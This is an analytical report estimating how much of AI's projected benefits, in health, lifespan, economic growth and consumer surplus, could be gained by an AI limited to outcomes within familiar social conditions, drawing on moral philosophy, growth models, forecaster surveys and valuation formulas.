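# How much of AI's projected value could be had without radical social change

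## What does it mean for a benefit of AI to lie within familiar conditions?

People who forecast the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to group very different benefits together. A cure for cancer would give patients a life without the disease, which most people already have. A lifespan of 1,000 years would be unprecedented. A galaxy of digital minds, meaning people who run as software, would mostly benefit beings who do not exist yet and who would be unlike any person so far.

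Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has predicted benefits at both ends of this range in a single forecast. In an interview reported in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he predicted a "golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years, in which AI cures major diseases and helps solve the energy problem, and said that people would eventually explore the galaxy. Eight months earlier, Fortune (2025) quoted him on "much healthier and longer lifespans" and on a colonisation of the galaxy beginning in 2030.

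One could accept the changes in such a forecast that are closest to present life and decline those furthest from it. We can call an AI outcome-conservative if its designers allow it to bring about only outcomes within familiar conditions, however capable it is. Familiar conditions are states of the world close enough to what people have lived in that most moral outlooks agree on what is better and worse. Such an AI could find a cancer drug that no human chemist would have thought of, but its designers would not allow it to replace the human species, even with something it judged superior.

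### Why anyone would want the restriction

The main argument comes from moral philosophy. Scott Alexander (2018), a psychiatrist and essayist, begins *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* by noting that grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. He finds the same pattern in surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. We can say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea without settling which question captures real happiness, but we have to settle it to rank Costa Rica against Finland.

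Moral outlooks diverge in the same way, but more sharply. People learned their moral concepts from ordinary cases, so a utilitarian (who judges acts by the welfare they produce), a religious believer and someone who thinks in terms of rules all agree that charity is good and that stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to their limits, in Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian's outlook leads to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and the believer's to everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Neither would consider the other's world even second best. Alexander admits that the comparison with strength fails here, since someone with a champion's grip usually has fairly strong arms too, so he uses the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map instead. The Red and Green Lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations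 can take either. Past West Oakland, the Red Line runs to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

The split also occurs within individual people's views. Alexander writes that utilitarianism works fine while it is hard to create and destroy people. If it became easy, one version would recommend creating as many people as possible and another would recommend creating none, and he finds both awful. Digital minds would make it easy, because software is easy to copy.

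*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) concerns how an AI might infer what people value from their behavior. People show their attitudes to only some outcomes, so the AI has to predict the rest, and statistical prediction is difficult for outcomes without precedent. The AI also has more to predict when it can affect more outcomes. A system that only picks the next song in a playlist needs an accurate picture of very few. Limiting a powerful AI to familiar outcomes would roughly limit it to those covered by its data.

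Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective tends towards catastrophe. They propose constraining the AI's capability and argue that the right amount of constraint still yields valuable outcomes. An outcome-conservative AI would keep its capability, but their result also gives reason for caution about it, because a written definition of "familiar" would be part of a fixed objective and could be wrong too.

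*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews the most closely related technical methods, which penalise an AI for side effects. Relative reachability penalises actions that make desirable states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Both penalties track how much the AI changes. Curing cancer would change a great deal but still leave people in conditions they recognise, so an AI under a strict penalty might avoid a cure that an outcome-conservative AI would pursue.

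A reader of Alexander's essay suggested a rule that comes closer. It uses a set of utility functions, one for each moral outlook, scaled so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, and selects the action whose lowest expected score across the set is highest. As long as staying put remains an option, the selected action's expected score is no worse than that of staying put under any of the outlooks. This rule is looser than outcome conservatism because it permits an unprecedented world that scores well under every outlook.

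Alexander's argument seems to apply to more people than he says. He says it troubles only ethical subjectivists like himself, who think morality depends on people's own conception of it, and that anyone who believes in moral facts should just do what is actually ethical. But someone who is sure that moral facts exist, and unsure which moral outlook has them right, faces the same problem when outlooks that agree in familiar conditions diverge in unfamiliar ones.

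The more damaging objection is that people can agree about ordinary cases and all be wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, points to the Romans, who congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. He argues that almost every society has had blind spots of that size, and that ours is in no better position to notice its own. He also calculates that if someone is 95% confident, for each of 15 independent practices, that the practice is not a moral catastrophe, her confidence that none of them is should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. These numbers are illustrative, though Williams thinks a realistic list would look worse.

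An outcome-conservative AI in ancient Rome would presumably have produced a richer, healthier Rome that still had slaves. This is a strong reason against making the restriction permanent. It is a weaker reason for lifting it early, because Williams advises speeding up moral inquiry and keeping resources and flexibility in reserve, and people who have already remade themselves may find it hard to turn back. Williams also writes as a moral realist, so a strict subjectivist could reject the objection, though few people would want to dismiss the Roman example. His examples also show a weakness in the definition of familiar conditions. Abortion and the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year in the United States are both ordinary parts of present life, yet people disagree bitterly about them, so agreement within familiar conditions is a matter of degree.

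### Sorting the gains

This report sorts AI's benefits into three groups by how far they depart from conditions people have already lived in. A benefit is familiar if a sizeable population already enjoys the end result, as people in rich countries enjoy high incomes and long lives. It is borderline if it moderately extends what exists, such as by adding ten years of healthy life on average. It is radical if it requires new arrangements of work, family, government or personhood. No published study appears to divide AI's benefits this way, and another author could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

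Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, provides several test cases in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which sketches what could follow within five to ten years of very powerful AI. He thinks cancer cases and cancer deaths could both fall by 95% or more. This benefit lies within familiar conditions, since most people already live their whole lives without getting cancer. Part of it may come anyway. Amodei puts the current fall in cancer death rates at about 2% a year. If that continued for a century, the rate would drop to about 13% of today's (own arithmetic), so much of AI's contribution would be to bring the gain sooner.

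Whether ten more years of healthy life would be a familiar gain depends on who gets them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts global life expectancy at birth at roughly 73 years in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Ten more years would bring the world to about 83, which would be familiar because a few rich countries are already there. Another ten on top of 83 would be borderline, because many people live to 93 but no country averages it.

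Amodei also expects the human lifespan to double to 150, and calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But he notes that the earlier increase came mostly from preventing childhood deaths. Plenty of 75-year-olds were alive in 1900, whereas nobody has ever lived to 150, and people plan careers, marriages, inheritance and pensions on the assumption that nobody will, so the change would be radical even if it is on trend. Bostrom goes further and supposes that medicine holds everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. He classes this as a "mundane" consideration, meaning one that educated modern people would not find outlandish given the technology, and reserves "arcane" for topics such as digital minds with moral status. His categories sort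 topics by how strange they seem, but a 1,400-year life is still well on the radical side if the test is whether anyone has lived that way.

Digital minds would clearly fall outside familiar conditions, because they would change who counts as a person. Amodei leaves out mind uploading, the copying of a human brain into software, because he thinks it probably lies beyond the five to ten years he considers.

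The gain that is hard to classify as familiar or radical is the one he calls a better baseline of human experience. Many people have had moments of love, creative inspiration or meditative peace, and he suggests that such moments could fill a larger fraction of their lives. A life made up almost entirely of these familiar moments would be unfamiliar, and nobody can report whether the moments would keep their worth. A slight increase would be a familiar gain and a total one would be radical, with no obvious dividing line between them. Anyone estimating this benefit therefore has to state first how large an increase they mean.

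What counts as familiar also changes over time. Amodei lists birth control and fertility treatment among the advances of the past 70 years, and both changed family life in ways unfamiliar to people in 1950. A society could reach a lifespan of 150 by adding ten years at a time, each a moderate increase. Outcome conservatism would then limit the speed of change.

### Results, methods, shares and amounts

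AI can produce a familiar result by unfamiliar means. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI, each more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Together they achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. Old age without cancer is a familiar condition, but the datacenter that produced it would be unfamiliar and would keep running after cancer was eliminated. On a loose reading, an outcome-conservative AI has to keep only its intended results within familiar conditions. On a strict reading, it has to keep all its effects within them, including what its existence does to work and government. The sorting rule applies only to the end result, so the sum of the familiar gains is an upper limit on the gains that would qualify under the strict reading.

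The share of projected value that lies within familiar conditions is also different from the amount. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, for a total of 10²³. The roughly 8 billion people alive today are less than one ten-trillionth of that (own arithmetic). He estimates that computers around the stars could instead run simulated minds amounting to 10³⁸ human lives per century. Perfect health for everyone now living is a tiny share of what AI might bring if all these potential lives count equally with present ones, but it could be nearly all of it if they count for nothing. The amount is the same either way, because the same 8 billion people are healthy. Philosophers' arguments over how far a "common-sense utopia", roughly the present world without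 its evils, falls short of the best possible future are about the share.

### Putting numbers on a gain

Economists compare gains with a utility function, a formula that turns income or years of life into a measure of welfare. An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and a number called curvature, written γ (gamma), sets how quickly extra income adds less welfare as income rises. The usual formula for an income c, measured as a multiple of today's, is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ = 1. With the logarithm, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. When γ = 2, the formula becomes −1/c, so doubling today's income adds 0.5, which is half of the most that any amount of income growth could add (own arithmetic).

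Bostrom made the same point informally in 2003, when he remarked that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he added that future technology might let people buy things that money cannot buy now, such as far longer lives and greater mental powers. It is not clear that these radical gains would lose their value as quickly.

The standard tool for valuing gains in health is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose that 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The measure is based on what people give up for small changes in risk to lives of ordinary length, and it may not hold for a tenth century of life. The VSL also tends to rise with income. Bostrom cites work by the economists Hall and Jones, who found that as societies grow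 richer, extra consumption loses value quickly while extra years of life do not.

Discounting means giving later benefits less weight, by a fixed percentage a year. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5% as much as the same benefit today. Some reasons for discounting are practical, such as the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. The other reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. Utilitarians commonly reject pure time preference for moral questions.

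The opportunity cost here is the value of the radical gains that an outcome-conservative AI would forgo or delay. It can depend heavily on the discount rate, as Bostrom's 2026 figures illustrate. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, and compares an AI that adds 20 years with one that raises the total to 1,400. If every year counts equally, people who settle for the extra 20 years give up 1,340. At a 3% annual discount rate, 40 years are worth 23.1 years at present value, 60 are worth 27.7, and 1,400 are worth 33.3. The first 20 extra years then add 4.6, and the next 1,340 add only 5.7 (own arithmetic, which treats each length as certain and every year as equally good).

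It also matters whether people forgo the radical gains forever or only wait for them. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that if the total number of good lives is what counts, a delay of more than 10 million years would be worth accepting to cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years. But people alive today cannot wait that long, and about 170,000 of them die every day.

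## How much economic growth is projected, and how much of it would leave work and income as they are?

Higher income is probably the most closely studied of AI's possible benefits, but projections differ enormously. In the lowest, AI raises productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In the highest, output grows by 30% a year and doubles every 2.6 years (own arithmetic). A higher income counts as a familiar gain if a sizeable population already lives on that much. But most households today live mainly on wages, and they might no longer do so under the fastest projected growth.

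Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when the same workers and machines produce more.

### Adding up the savings on tasks

The simplest way to project growth is to estimate which tasks AI makes cheaper and by how much. If AI cuts costs by 20% in tasks that make up 10% of all costs, the economy saves 2% of its costs and can produce about 2% more. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. The economist Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and projected that TFP would rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He explained in Fortune (2024) that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade, with an average saving of about 14%.

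Other economists have used the same kind of reasoning with different inputs and reached higher figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Aghion and Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, around ten times Acemoglu's figure. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the countries most exposed to it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projected in 2025 that AI would raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

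*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a much larger gain of about 20% over ten years, based on experiments with people doing consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by the projected productivity effect (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%). This figure looks too high. Acemoglu multiplied four numbers rather than three, and he expected AI to affect only 4.6% of tasks within a decade. The formula also requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. If the 175.1% means that a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by about 64%. Using 64% lowers the estimate to about 7%, and also using Acemoglu's share of tasks lowers it to 1.7% (own arithmetic). That is still two and a half times his original figure, because the experiments used better AI.

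Gains of this size would leave work and income much as they are. US productivity has recently grown by about 1% a year, so a 7% gain is roughly seven years of growth at that rate. But the rule works well only for small savings, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI did a large part of the economy's work for almost nothing.

### When some of the work becomes free

Suppose AI takes over 30% of the tasks in an economy at no cost, and the people who did them move to the other 70%. How much output rises depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, every task is essential, much as a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses to treat many patients.

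The standard formula raises the output of each task, yᵢ, to the power (σ−1)/σ, adds up the results, and raises the total to the power σ/(σ−1). If each task starts with one unit of labour, total output is 1. When σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds zero to the sum. Such a task no longer limits total output, but it can't make up for low output in other tasks. If AI can do a share s of the tasks in unlimited amounts, each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) units of labour. The sum is then (1−s) × (1/(1−s))^((σ−1)/σ), and total output is (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.5, automating 30% of tasks in this way roughly doubles output, and automating half of them quadruples it.

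Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the same structure but get smaller gains from a similar exercise. They hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so no workers move between tasks, and the exponent becomes −σ/(1−σ). They also prefer a σ of 0.3. The table shows how much both choices affect the gains (own arithmetic).

| Share of tasks made free | σ | Output if nobody moves | Output if workers move |
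|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.17 times | 1.67 times |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.43 times | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.69 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.00 times | 4.00 times |

Their case for a low σ rests partly on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which they treat as an upper limit on σ. A review of that literature argues for 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. They also point out that a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that a smaller share of income is spent on it, as one would expect if it cannot easily replace other things.

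Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and so a third of GDP. Even if AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 18%. That figure assumes that half the workforce would then sit idle, which seems odd. If those people moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, while machines and buildings stayed where they were, GDP would rise by about 48% (own arithmetic, with σ = 0.3).

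The larger estimates depend on the generous assumptions that an accountant who moves into nursing or plumbing would be as good at it as the people already doing it, and that the AI would cost nothing to run. The formula also gives the size of a one-off rise in output, but not its timing. A 48% gain spread over 20 years would add about two percentage points to annual growth during that period and nothing afterwards.

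Income would still come from work in this calculation. In the simple version of the formula, labour is the only input with a price, so average wages rise in step with output. If AI made half of all tasks free, half of the workforce would have to move to other tasks, but they would all still be paid for their work.

### How fast the bottlenecks could disappear

AI could also keep taking over more tasks, including some of the research that improves machines. Jones and Tonetti's study of US history suggests that much growth comes from removing "weak links", the tasks that hold up production. They estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would have been lost. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks, but those tasks mattered less and less.

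They project this process at two speeds. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so by that point the model no longer describes a real economy.

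Labour's share of income depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, the owners of capital receive all the income. If people remain essential for some tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that their services are nearly free. Jones and Tonetti also consider an intermediate case, in which the share of tasks done by people approaches zero without ever reaching it, and labour keeps about 64% of income. A tiny set of tasks done by people could therefore support everyone's wages, provided those tasks were essential.

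At the slower speed, growth is practically the same in these three cases for 75 years. Economic statistics could therefore look ordinary for decades whether or not wages will survive.

The numbers are uncertain, however. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and they call this a "heroic" measurement. They estimate that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If automation had actually happened half as fast as the tool reported, that lower limit would drop to 0.1 points. The faster projection also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, while US GDP grew by about 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025.

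Others expect the bottlenecks to ease sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth takes off. He notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

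### What growth of 30% a year would take

The case for explosive growth begins with the scarcity of workers. A company can build a second factory, but it then has to find workers for it. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, output could grow as fast as the stock of machines.

This alone would not produce 30% growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that capital is worth 2.5 years of output and that each year a fifth of output is invested and 5% of capital wears out. Capital then grows by 3% a year. For it to grow by 30%, people would have to invest 87.5% of output, or capital would have to be more than four times as productive as it is now (own arithmetic).

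Improving machines could close that gap. If machines did every task and became 10% more productive each year, about the rate in Jones and Tonetti's computer projection, growth would start at 13% a year. Better machines would contribute 10 points of that, and more machines the other 3. As each machine produced more, the same fifth of output would buy more new ones, and growth would pass 30% after about 11 years (own arithmetic). Explosive growth thus depends on machines that can do every task and keep improving.

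*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers this kind of feedback in more detail. It links the computing power used for AI to the tasks AI can do, and those tasks to investment, innovation and growth. It also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of building up capital very quickly. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, so the model is better suited to working out what follows from a belief about AI than to deciding which belief is right.

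Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Karger and colleagues report that the two put the odds of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend could each prevent it. Physical limits seem especially hard to avoid, because an economy that doubles every 2.6 years also has to double its output of power stations, chips and copper, or use much less of them per dollar of output.

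### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues collected nine official forecasts of average US growth for 2025 to 2029, from editions published in 2025 and early 2026. Eight of them, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and the International Monetary Fund, lie between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. The White House budget office forecasts 2.8%. The two forecasts that extend to the late 2040s, from the Congressional Budget Office and the OECD, give 1.3% and 1.6%.

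Karger and colleagues also ran their own survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. The experts were paid $100 an hour, and people took eight hours on average, so the answers are more careful than those in a typical poll. But only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey (own arithmetic). The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

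Respondents forecast growth both overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

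| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| People working on AI | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures for rapid AI are surprisingly low for a scenario in which machines outdo people at most work. Economists most often attributed this to the time people take to adopt new technology, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could themselves slow growth.

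The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for the rapid scenario in the late 2040s, they found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it would arrive. Better AI may therefore not settle the disagreement until its effects on output are clearer.

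### What each rate of growth would change

Growth of about 2.5% a year would leave the way work is organised largely as it is, but the mix of jobs would change. The economists expect care and service jobs to rise from 46% of the US labour force in 2025 to 52.5% in 2050, and blue-collar jobs to fall from 13% to 11%. They expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 58.3%, partly because the population is ageing. Changes of this kind have been going on for decades.

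At 3% to 5% growth, the mix of jobs would change more. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect care and service work to reach 57% of jobs by 2050 and blue-collar work to fall to 8%, while office and professional work stays at about a fifth. They expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of wealth, up from 71%.

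These levels of growth, labor force participation and inequality all have precedents, but the blue-collar share of jobs would be a historical low. The US economy grew by 4.06% a year between 1951 and 1973, and participation was last this low before women entered the workforce in large numbers. But many adults without jobs at that time lived on a husband's wage. If AI had replaced the jobs, both members of a couple might be out of work and need another source of income. So people who kept their jobs would probably find this pace of growth familiar, while some of the others would depend on new forms of public support.

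US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion if AI progressed rapidly and brought the growth economists expect from that, compared with $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. The extra $11 trillion, or 25%, is a reasonable guess at what very capable AI might add while most income still came from work. It understates AI's total contribution, because the overall forecast already includes some AI progress.

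Growth near 10% a year would double income roughly every seven years. China grew about that fast for three decades, largely by adopting technology that other countries already had. Wages could remain the main source of income if people were still essential for some tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's intermediate case. But a worker might have to change occupations several times as machines took over one task after another.

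At 30% annual growth, wages would probably no longer be the main source of income, because growth that fast seems to require machines that can do nearly everything. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless the state redistributes income. People without capital would then depend on public payments or part-ownership of the machines. This gain would count as radical under the sorting rule because it requires new arrangements of work and government. A poor country might still end up with an income level that richer countries already have. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply income by almost 14, an increase that would take about 106 years at 2.5% (own arithmetic).

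### Evidence from 2026

Software is a good test of these ideas because programmers adopted AI early and their output is easy to count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

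Far less of this reached users. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, even lower than the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find customers.

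If 2.8 times as much code produces 1.3 times as many releases, and σ is 0.25, the weak-links formula implies that unlimited code would produce only about 1.33 times as many (own arithmetic, assuming that the human part of the work stays the same). On this rough calculation, faster coding has already delivered nearly all the gains it can. Further gains would have to come from AI that also does the reviewing and deciding, and people may well hand over more of that.

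*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers, also found a small effect on output. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but it increased code contributions by only an estimated 3.6%. The dataset is from January 2026 and may miss much of the effect of newer tools.

Evidence that AI is raising productivity across the whole economy is mixed. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains seen in individual studies were not yet showing up in national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, though he warned that this did not settle the question. AI's effect on national productivity is hard to isolate because productivity also rises and falls for other reasons.

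The evidence on jobs is no clearer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for a product, which can be much less than what it is worth to them. The difference, called consumer surplus, is large for AI chatbots because many people use them for free.

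Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the value of generative AI to American users by asking whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted at each price to calculate that the average user would want $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gave a surplus of $172 billion a year. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

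$183 billion is about 0.6% of US GDP, which is around $30 trillion (own arithmetic). Acemoglu projected task savings of roughly the same percentage after ten years. Chatbots may already be giving consumers an uncounted benefit as large as the whole productivity gain he expected by 2034. This benefit clearly comes from familiar activities, since 83% of users look up information with the tools and about half use them for writing or practical advice.

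The figure could be wrong in either direction. The question was hypothetical, and people may name a different price when real money is at stake. The researchers counted no value above $500 a month, although 12% of respondents turned down that amount. Some of the value may come from keeping up with others. A worker whose colleagues all use AI might want a lot of money to give it up alone, but much less if the colleagues gave it up too.

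The benefit is also very uneven, and a small group of heavy users accounts for most of it. The median user would give up chatbots for a month in exchange for about $11, less than a tenth of the average. If every user valued them at $11 a month, the surplus in March would have been about $16 billion (own arithmetic).

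## How much is the extra income worth to people?

Ten years of 30% growth would make people almost 14 times richer, but presumably would not make their lives 14 times better. Limiting AI to providing familiar living standards would lose little of the improvement if most of it came with the first few doublings of income, but could lose far more if every doubling were worth as much as the last. How much would be lost depends mostly on the curvature γ, which sets how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

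### A formula with a ceiling

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts income and survival on a single scale. He wanted to know what risk of human extinction would be worth running for faster growth, but his formula is just as useful for comparing levels of income. It adds a constant, ū ("u-bar"), to the usual utility formula, and gives the value of a year of life to someone who consumes an amount c:

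u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Consumption is the goods and services a person uses, with today's US average set at 1. Death has a value of zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without ū, being alive would always have a lower value than death.

He sets ū using the value of a statistical life. A typical US figure is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The curve's slope at today's US consumption level is 1 whatever γ is, so u(1) must equal 6. This makes ū equal to 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2, and 6.5 when γ = 3.

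With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it stays below 7 however much people consume. Utility has a ceiling for every γ above 1. With γ = 1 it has no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility.

The table shows how much of the possible gain an average American would get from three increases in consumption (own arithmetic). The 25% increase matches what economists' forecasts imply very capable AI might add to US output by 2050. The possible gain has no ceiling when γ = 1, so that row shows shares of the gain from a 55-fold rise in consumption, a figure taken from one of Jones's examples.

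| γ | Ceiling | 25% more | 5 times as much | 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6% | 40% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 11% | 55% | 68% |
| 2 | 7 | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 36% | 96% | 99% |

Five times the average US income is $200,000 a year per person. Some people already live at about that level. An adult needs about $250,300 a year to be in the world's top 1%, a group of tens of millions, according to the World Inequality Lab, which tracks income and wealth. But no country's average is close to that. Some of what rich people buy also depends on others being poorer, such as a housekeeper's time or the best plot on the beach. So although a fivefold rise would be familiar for one household, for a whole society it would at best be on the border of radical social change.

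The ceiling also limits the size of the gain. With γ = 2, unlimited income would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, or 17%. For someone with 40 years left, that is worth about as much as 6.7 more years at today's standard of living. With γ = 1, even a fivefold rise in income would be worth 10.7 more years (my own arithmetic, without discounting).

### Raising everyone to the US level

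Most people in the world could gain a lot from incomes that are already ordinary elsewhere. World GDP per person was about $25,955 in 2025, adjusted for price differences between countries (purchasing power parity), according to the IMF projection in Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). That is about 29% of the US figure of about $88,000 (own arithmetic, from a GDP of $30 trillion and 340 million people).

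The average hides large differences in income. Storyboard18's *World's richest 10% take over half of global income* (2026) reports that the top tenth receives 53% of the world's income and the poorest half 8%, which leaves 39% for the people in between. The next table applies these shares to world GDP and estimates what people would gain if everyone below the US average rose to it and nobody else's income fell (own arithmetic).

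| Group | Average, compared with the US | Gain if γ = 1 | Gain if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half | 5% | 3.1 | 20.2 |
| Middle 40% | 29% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Richest tenth | 156% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole world, per person | 29% | 2.0 | 11.1 |

With γ = 1, the average person would gain 2.0 units of utility every year, a third of the value of a year of life at the US standard of living. That is more than the 1.6 an average American would gain from a fivefold rise in income.

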